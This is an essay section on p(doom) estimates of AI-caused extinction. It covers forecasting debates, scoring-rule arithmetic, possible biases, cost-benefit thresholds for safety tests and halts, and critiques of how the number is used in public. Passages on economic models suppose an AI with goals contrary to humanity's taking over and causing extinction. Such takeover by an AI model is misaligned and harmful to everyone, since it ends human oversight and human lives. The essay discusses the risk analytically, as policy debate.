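Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Hinton more or less agrees. He called them wild guesses, and Scribner also quotes him using the phrase "gut feeling". When Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters wrote for the 2022 tournament, they found the kind of speculation anyone might produce. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

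Alexander defends such numbers anyway, partly because words like "very unlikely" are vaguer. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to reflect how much the person giving it knows. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of coming up heads, and so does a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask. When people mention Bengio's 20 percent, Alexander says, they are citing a well-informed person's reasoning, much as they do when they say that climatologists believe in global warming.

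Alexander's best example is Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests. If Samotsvety gives a president a 17 percent chance of impeachment, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using that number than by picking another, because events that the team rates at 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time. That's a good answer to the claim that one-off events can't have probabilities, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because the trader's confidence comes from the team's record on similar questions. Alexander concedes that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

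In *69 contra scott alexander on probability*, an episode of their podcast *Increments*, Chugg and Masrani dispute all five of Scott Alexander's arguments. They are especially scornful of his claim that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. That answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Ignorance gives 50 percent if the options are "destroyed" and "not destroyed", but 33 percent if "badly damaged" is added as a third. Alexander's point is that nobody is that ignorant, which is true, but it leaves no neutral starting point.

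Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him less than it seems. They say they largely agree with him about unique events. He says that anyone who doubts a number can ask what supports it, and they object that very little supports the numbers for AI extinction.

Price (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that decision makers often have nothing better than rough expert estimates, and have to work with them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Price's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA engineers put the risk of disaster at about 1 in 100 launches,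 while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Nobody had run a large statistical trial. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was about right.

The case shows that a rough expert estimate can be far better than an official one. But Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and Price acknowledges that expertise is less clear-cut for AI, with major figures on both sides. His argument shows that governments can't avoid making a judgment, but not that any particular p(doom) is a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid making a judgment either. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commented under their essay that they can't be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain.

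Nobody can check a judgment about extinction against the outcome, but people can check whether their own judgments are consistent. Carlsmith's test, from a later essay, is that an estimate today should equal the average of the estimates a person might hold in the future, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone at 1 percent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they will one day be at 10 percent. That possibility alone adds 2 percentage points to the average, so their estimate today should be at least 2 percent. In general, nobody should give more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will rise *x*-fold.

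Carlsmith's own 5 percent estimate failed this kind of consistency check. He had given a 65 percent chance that the relevant AI would exist by 2070, which implied a risk of about 8 percent (5 ÷ 0.65) once it existed. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than an 8 percent risk would justify.

The same rule applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Under it, Yampolskiy's highest figure, 99.999999 percent, implies at most a one in a million chance that he will ever lower his estimate to 99 percent.

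It can be reasonable to expect one's estimate to rise. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. The risk of death is 8 percent. A sign further along will show whether there is a waterfall. The risk will probably rise to 10 percent, but it may drop to zero, and the probability-weighted average is still 8 percent. A skeptic can likewise expect to worry a little more as powerful AI gets closer. But if they jump to 50 percent on seeing exactly what they had predicted, their old estimate was wrong.

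The test catches inconsistency, but a consistent person can still be badly wrong. Carlsmith warns against taking the test too far and says people who find their old number was much too low should just say "oops" and change it.

### Track records

Forecasters who can't explain a number may still ask people to trust their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an excellent record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. They add that forecasters can have a good record and still habitually exaggerate tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large consequences.

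Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. Those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, while G never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one in a million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of beating G under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. F would need around a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

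Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck in the questions swamps the tiny difference in skill. In a tournament, forecasters usually answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1 percent, and all that luck cancels out. Redoing the calculation for shared questions, with *e* standing for G's floor of 0.01, gives a much smaller number:

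| Scoring rule | F's average gain per question | Variance of the gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | e²/4 | e²/4 | about 11/e², or 110,000 |
| Brier | e³/3 | e⁴/3 | about 8/e², or 80,000 |

The last column gives the number of questions usually needed for a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead, which is 2.7 times the variance divided by the square of the average gain. Either way, the answer is roughly 10 ÷ 0.01², or 100,000. Of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1 percent. G's forecasts imply that ten of those events will happen, and about five do.

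So the published figures overstate the difficulty by a factor of a thousand for one rule and ten million for the other. The conclusion still holds in practice, because no forecaster answers close to 100,000 questions. A contest only about rare events would need about 1,000 questions, but it would measure skill at forecasting rare events in general, and AI extinction may be unlike the others.

Forecasts of amounts, such as how many people AI disasters will kill, are also hard to test. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses proofs that the standard scoring rules can't reliably distinguish forecasts that differ in how they treat extremes. Waiting for a disaster and then checking who predicted it wouldn't help. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that judging people only on the extreme events that happened encourages them to exaggerate, since someone who always predicts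 disaster will look best whenever one occurs.

The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, to avoid the long wait for outcomes. This method has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where there is little evidence to find, because the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the previously published medians, which could make estimates converge even if nobody has learned anything.

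Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts extinction question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The middle 90 percent of human researchers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which include published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. That might reflect better judgment, but price is a crude measure of ability and the study can't establish the reason.

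### Which way are the estimates biased?

No test can reveal bias in p(doom) estimates the way a few elections would reveal that a forecaster always favors the incumbent, so people argue about who is likely to be biased and why.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. Like King, they suspect that some people report a high p(doom) to show that they belong. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, so people worried about AI may be more likely to take it up. Carlsmith similarly writes that the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected" for concern about it.

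They also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts zero on something that then happens. They argue that an unsure forecaster will therefore pick a number near the top of their range. This argument is less convincing because, as they note in a footnote, the rule rewards people for reporting the average of their range. Someone torn between 0.1 and 10 percent should say about 5 percent anyway.

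Other biases would make the estimates too low. Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly but was still startled when he used the new ones, and he suspects that people worry too little about dangers they know only in the abstract. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also shrink an estimate. Price adds that people with something to lose from a warning have a reason to dismiss whoever gives it, and AI companies have a great deal to lose. The biases in both directions are plausible, but nobody has measured how large any of them is.

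Narayanan and Kapoor mention that estimates might be too low, but leave the possibility aside. They find the reasons for it less persuasive and put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions take away freedom. Price puts the burden on people who dismiss the danger, because if they are wrong everyone could die. Price and the other two disagree about which mistake would be worse, and a more accurate p(doom) wouldn't settle that.

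## Does the number change what anyone should do?

A rough estimate may be good enough if the right decision is the same across a wide range of values. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, took roughly this view in *AI #42: The Wrong Answer*, a December 2023 post that answered Roose's article. He usually says 60 percent when people ask, but his real estimate changes constantly, and he doesn't try to track it because "the exact answer matters little". He wrote that the general category the estimate falls into is what matters. Shapira, the podcast host, similarly grants that debating 30 versus 70 percent would be a waste of time if most people put the risk between 10 and 90 percent.

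Mowshowitz does think very low estimates would change the decision. A week earlier, in *AI #41*, he discussed an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that put the risk at about 1 percent. He thought they were badly wrong, but agreed that a risk that small would be acceptable, given the alternatives.

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a LessWrong post, argues that priorities would be much the same for any estimate from 1 to 99 percent. It estimates that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each have less than a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so even a 1 percent risk from AI this century would make AI the top priority. The post also argues that the most useful projects would hardly change, because people need to try as many things as possible, and quickly.

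A 1 percent risk from AI could be the largest threat to humanity's existence and still be worth taking for what AI offers. Someone choosing a career or a charity may only need to rank the threats, but a government deciding whether to permit a new system has to know whether the risk is too high to accept.

A commenter who works on setting priorities said the post contradicted their experience, and that they would rather have credible estimates than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. The estimates would help set budgets and show whether some actions do more good than harm. For example, a country that races a rival to build advanced AI is betting that the rival's use of it would be worse than an accident with its own AI. Another commenter pointed out that the biggest risk isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on, since that also depends on how much anyone can reduce it.

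Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested making AI developers buy insurance against an apocalypse, with some payments going out in advance. The premium would depend directly on p(doom). According to *AI #41*, Scott Alexander's response used the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent. The AI experts' 3 percent would mean a much higher premium. Mowshowitz doubted that any real insurer would sell at the lower price.

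### Cheap measures and long halts

A simple calculation shows when people with very different estimates should agree. Suppose a measure would remove a share *r* of the risk, at a cost *c* that we count as a share of everything at stake. If the risk without the measure is *p*, the measure saves *p* × *r*, so it is worth taking when

*p* × *r* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*r*.

As an illustration, if a set of compulsory safety tests costs 0.5 percent as much as a catastrophe would and removes 10 percent of the risk, it is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5 percent. If a long halt to AI development costs 20 percent as much as a catastrophe would and removes half the risk, it is worth adopting only when the probability is above 20 ÷ 50 = 40 percent.

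| Risk without the measure | Net gain from tests | Net gain from a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.4 points | −19.5 points |
| 10% | +0.5 | −15 |
| 40% | +3.5 | 0 |
| 90% | +8.5 | +25 |

People who put the risk at 10 percent and at 90 percent agree about the tests but strongly disagree about the halt. The exact number therefore matters little for cheap precautions but a lot for the most disputed measures. But at 1 percent, even the tests aren't worth it unless they cost less than 0.1 percent. Disagreement about cost can matter just as much. If the halt cost 4 percent instead of 20, it would be worth taking at a risk of 8 percent.

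One writer, who has privately given a p(doom) of 12 percent, does not think an estimate above 10 percent settles what to do. The writer imagines someone in 1900 who saw a 20 percent chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect. That person could reasonably oppose a ban on industrial machinery, though an opponent could accuse them of playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

The writer also thinks a pause would be dangerous. They guess that a 30-year pause would carry at least a 15 percent chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilization. They compare this with a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone and then builds a civilization 70 percent as valuable as the one humans would have built. On those numbers, the expected loss of the future's value is 3 percent from AI (0.10 × 0.30) and about 15 percent from the pause.

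Many people would see no value in a successor that murdered humanity, but even then the loss from AI would be only 10 percent. A bigger problem is that a nuclear war could happen in the next 30 years even without a pause. Only the *extra* risk of war counts against pausing, and we can't work out how large that is from the writer's 15 percent.

One weakness of the *c*/*r* rule is that it assumes a measure removes the same share of the risk however high the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent may expect so many things to go wrong that fixing one of them would barely help. Some LessWrong users therefore prefer to think in odds. The table shows the effect of a measure that halves the odds of doom.

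| Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

This measure helps most in the middle of the range, and it never reduces the risk by more than about 17 percentage points. If a halt worked this way and had a downside of 20 percent, it wouldn't be worthwhile at any p(doom). Someone whose p(doom) is 90 percent can't tell whether to support a halt without some idea of how it would reduce the danger.

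### How much risk would a planner accept?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In their best case, AI does all the work and its goals match human flourishing. The economy then grows roughly as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. In their worst cases, an AI with other goals takes over and humanity dies out, immediately or later.

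In one analysis, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk. If nothing could eliminate the risk, the planner might choose not to build the technology at all.

The result depends on how much better life can get. In a simplified version of the problem, life is worth *u* a year now and would be worth *v* a year after the boom, and the risk of immediate extinction is *p*. Building the technology is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *v* > *u*, which means

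*p* < 1 − *u*/*v*.

If unlimited wealth could make life at most 25 percent better, the planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − 1/1.25 = 20 percent. If it could make life ten times better, the limit would be 90 percent. Two planners who agree that the risk is 30 percent could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about how much wealth can improve life.

In Growiec and Prettner's main model, the benefit of extra wealth shrinks quickly enough that well-being has an upper limit. They say their result reverses only if there is no such limit, a possibility they take from a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones. The gains from growth can then outweigh the loss from extinction, but the planner would still pay a lot to make extinction less likely.

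Mowshowitz complained that two earlier economic models of AI practically assumed their conclusions. That is partly true of this model too, but it is still useful because it identifies the assumption that people need to argue about. Growiec and Prettner go further and conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety. That is harder to establish, because the planner's willingness to pay shows how much a lower risk would be worth but not whether more spending would achieve it. Real companies also face competitors, as the two economists stress, so they may take risks that a planner would refuse.

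### The difference an action makes

To decide on an action, people need to compare the risk if they take it with the risk if they don't. A single p(doom) averages the two. Suppose two people both say 20 percent, and both think there is an even chance of an international treaty on AI. One puts the risk at 35 percent without the treaty and 5 percent with it. The other puts it at 21 percent without the treaty and 19 percent with it. The first person thinks the treaty would cut the risk by 30 percentage points, and the second thinks it would cut it by only 2.

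Using the blended number can even lead to the wrong decision. Imagine someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent without the halt described above and 25 percent with it, and who is 90 percent sure that governments will impose it. Their p(doom) is

0.90 × 25% + 0.10 × 50% = 27.5%.

That is below the 40 percent threshold, but only because the person expects the halt to happen. Without the halt, the risk is 50 percent, which is above the threshold, so the halt seems worth it.

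Mowshowitz's own estimate similarly depends on what people do. If humanity were determined never to build human-level AI, he would put the risk very low. If people released everything freely and assumed that all technology was good, he would put it close to the chance of such AI arriving soon. His 60 percent lies between the two. *AI #42* recounts a Senate forum at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that it was a decision problem, not a probability. Mowshowitz said that isn't how probability works, but he understood the point.

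Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and whose p(doom) Shendruk lists as above 95 percent, wants people to stop trading these numbers. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says he spent two decades telling people not to swap made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and then they started swapping p(doom)s. He objects that a useful estimate has to depend on what people do, and that most people have no training in giving probabilities. He also avoids turning his own intuitions into numbers, because he thinks this may distort the intuitions. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

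Readers objected to that question too. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and since no policy can guarantee survival, people would also have to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable. One commenter compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years. But discussing policies can help resolve disagreements. Another commenter described two people who argued about the value of free speech without making progress, then quickly agreed when they discussed specific rules for social media.

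A third commenter said it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without giving an overall estimate. But they most valued estimates of the chance of a bad outcome under particular assumptions about the AI and the precautions people take, and so conceded much of Yudkowsky's first objection.

Other critics call p(doom) fatalistic because it can sound like a forecast of something nobody can change. Defenders reply that a forecast can include the forecaster's own plans. One defender, typing alone in a room, put the chance of saying "Zimbabwe" in the next minute at almost zero. A critic answered that the chance was low only because the defender had already chosen not to say it.

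Defenders also point out that the risk might differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between one person's best and worst choices, too little to affect that person's p(doom). But 0.01 percent of 8 billion people is 800,000, so an action could save hundreds of thousands of lives in expectation without visibly changing anyone's estimate. Governments could change the risk by much more, and the blended number is least useful to them.

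### P(doom) as a public statement

Lina Khan presented her 15 percent estimate as optimistic. That would be a high chance of a plane crash, but it is a fairly low estimate for someone who worries about AI. In the example above, a 15 percent risk would justify the safety tests but not the halt.

The label "doomer" is no clearer. *AI #41* quotes Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, as saying that half of people seem to think it means anyone above 5 percent and the other half anyone above 95 percent. Many of the people they argue about give estimates of 20 or 40 percent.

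People can also treat the number as a sign of which group someone belongs to, as Roose and King warned. Yudkowsky calls it "some sort of weird astrological sign". *In partial defence of p(doom)* says that someone at a leading AI company who gives less than 1 percent probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread disliked how often people with high or low estimates recommend ignoring anyone at the other end. There can also be pressure to give a low number. Russell observed at the Senate forum that the people with a financial interest in AI had said zero.

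Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a famous researcher who gives one is asking the public to trust the researcher's reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument against using these forecasts in policy. Shendruk also suspects that talk of extinction benefits people in the industry by distracting the public from the harm AI does now. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists more than 1,600 cases of harm or near harm. Her examples include a self-driving car that hit a child and scammers who used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

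Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a similar argument in late 2023. Asked about regulating AI, she said that existential risks were real but that people should also ask, "Existential to whom?" Her examples included an older person who gives their savings to a scammer imitating a grandchild's voice. Mowshowitz replied angrily that "existential" refers to death, not to how a loss feels.

Harford worries that AI is distracting people from other disasters, such as nuclear war and pandemics. He cites a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent. If both figures refer to disasters of the same size, other causes account for at least 3.5 percentage points of the total.

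He also doubts that even an accurate p(doom) would help much. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machines would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, they wouldn't have known to prepare for laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government can't tell from p(doom) which danger to prepare for.

That is a stronger objection than the charge of distraction. Shendruk's incident counts are evidence that AI is doing harm now, but not that this harm would get more attention if researchers stopped talking about extinction.

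Defenders of p(doom) say a number can convey how serious someone thinks the danger is. One LessWrong commenter describes AI safety researchers who seem cheerful and call the risk "high" when asked. Climate scientists say the same about climate change. You have to ask for a number to learn that some of the AI researchers think everyone will probably die.

The arguments about how audiences react rely mostly on anecdotes. When a clip of Mowshowitz stating his p(doom) circulated on Twitter, some people criticized him for not showing his calculations and others for disagreeing with superforecasters. Another writer avoids putting numbers in LessWrong posts because about half the comments are then about the number. The coverage of Hubinger's statement is more direct evidence that people can repeat a percentage without the deadline it applies to.

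Persuading people that the risk exists may not be the main difficulty. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that polls consistently found the American public accepted the risk and wanted AI to slow down, but didn't consider it a priority. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* thinks explaining how a development raises or lowers the risk is more convincing than citing a change in someone's number. They contrast p(doom) with the Doomsday Clock, which uses minutes to midnight to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. They think the clock worked because everyone understood it as a call for politicians to change course, and that it didn't need to represent a real probability.
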